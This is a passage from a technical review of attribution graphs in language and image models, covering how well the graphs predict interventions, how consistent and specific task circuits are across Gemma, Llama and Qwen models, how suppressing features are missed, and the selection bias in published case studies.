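The near-perfect agreement on signs is also weaker evidence than it looks. A vector of length 1 is probably tiny compared with the residual stream, so the test mainly confirms that the gradient has the right sign close to the starting point. Removing a feature entirely, as Mazur and colleagues did, is a harder test.

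As conversations got longer, the completeness and replacement scores went up while the correlations went down. Like the *DifFRACT* results, this suggests that we can't use these scores to judge how well a graph predicts interventions.

### Whether a circuit holds for a whole task

A graph may predict the effects of interventions on its own prompt without describing how the model usually does the task. Li and Subramani tested whether circuits for whole tasks are consistent, meaning that the same units matter on most examples of the task, and specific, meaning that removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing another task's circuit would.

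For each of 1,000 examples, they listed the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these lists. They measured consistency by reuse, the average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy on 200 held-out examples. The specificity gap is the loss from zeroing the task's own circuit minus the average loss from zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks. If accuracy on addition falls by 60 percentage points without the addition circuit and by 40 on average without one of the others, the gap is 20 points.

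The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard science questions of the ARC benchmark. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

| Units | Attribution method | Reuse, median | Specificity gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
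| Attention heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Much the same parts appeared for every task, so removing the circuit for Boolean logic could damage addition as much as removing the addition circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts appeared in all six circuits found with EAP-IG. Fourteen of them were MLP layers, and one was a head that mostly attends to the start of the text. These parts may do general work that every task needs. Only addition had parts that were clearly specific to it. Removing the parts of its circuit that were not in another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

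Neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific, but few of the neurons that mattered on one example also mattered on most others. This may be partly because the lists were so long. In a model with 229,376 neurons, the top 10% is about 22,900 neurons, and 4% of these is still about 900. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account for subject-verb agreement, so most neurons on a list this long probably matter very little. But Li and Subramani also found neurons much less consistent than heads and layers when they used shorter lists, including the top 1%.

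Removing the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy unchanged, so high attribution scores don't guarantee that a set of neurons is necessary, perhaps because other neurons can take over. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent, although Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary. They did not test transcoder features.

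Removing a behaviour by deleting its circuit is difficult. Deleting whole heads and layers would probably damage unrelated abilities, and deleting only the neurons found on one prompt may not remove the behaviour on other prompts.

### Features that matter because they are off

A graph can also mispredict an intervention because it omits the most important feature. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, familiar names switch off the "can't answer" features, so the graph leaves them out.

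Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature gets an input of 3 from the question and −4 from the familiar-name features. Its total is −1, so it doesn't fire and has no node in the graph. If we remove the familiar-name features, the total rises to 3, the feature fires, and the model may decline to answer. The graph doesn't predict this change because it has no edge for this path.

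One remedy is to trace an inactive feature, since a feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold is applied, whether or not it fires. Mazur and colleagues explain this input rather than the activation for this reason. The analyst still has to guess which of possibly millions of inactive features to trace.

Their study includes an example of suppression in an image model. The graph for a cat feature contains a feature that fires on the word "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. They tested this with interventions on 12 scenes that contained a dog, with three images for each. Reversing the sign of this feature alone produced no cats in the 36 images. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 images but produced a cat in only one. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 images. The combined intervention also used weaker settings, so the comparison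 doesn't isolate the suppressing feature's effect exactly, but it is good evidence that the negative edges reflect real suppression.

Error nodes also hide causes. When they dominate a graph, as on the scrambled malware request, researchers can delete an error term and see how the output changes, but this won't show what the missing part represents.

### The graph as a source of hypotheses

Researchers who use attribution graphs can reply that a graph is not the final answer. Ameisen and colleagues use graphs to propose explanations, then test them by perturbing the original model. They report that the results generally agreed with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. If a graph suggests that a feature for "Digital" leads the model to write a D, and suppressing that feature removes the D, then the feature matters in the original model, even if other parts of the graph are wrong.

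The reply is fair, but it only covers claims that someone tests, and researchers rarely test features that are missing from the graph or ranked low in it. A successful intervention may also fit more than one explanation. Both Copenhagen graphs imply that suppressing the Copenhagen features in layer 1 should make "Denmark" less likely, so this result would support both. Telling them apart requires an intervention for which they predict different results, such as suppressing the intermediate Denmark feature.

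The graphs should also lead to better hypotheses than methods that need less compute. Mazur and colleagues tested this with the image model's tendency to give objects their usual colour, so that the prompt "a white stop sign" produces a red one. They suppressed a feature for red, either alone or with three other features, on eight prompts with 30 images each. Their methods for choosing the three extra features included reading them off the attribution graph and taking those that most often fire together with the red feature.

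| Features suppressed | Requested colour appeared | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three chosen by co-activation | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Features chosen with the graph were not significantly better at producing the requested colour than features chosen by co-activation, but they destroyed the object less often. One person labelled the images without knowing which method had produced them. The graph-chosen features destroyed the object in all 30 images of a blue strawberry, perhaps because redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable.

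Mazur and colleagues looked through about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find their case studies. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. This is better than keeping only the successes, but it still leaves out graphs that suggested nothing testable. The success rates therefore apply only to graphs that looked informative, and a researcher who traces an arbitrary prompt will probably do worse.
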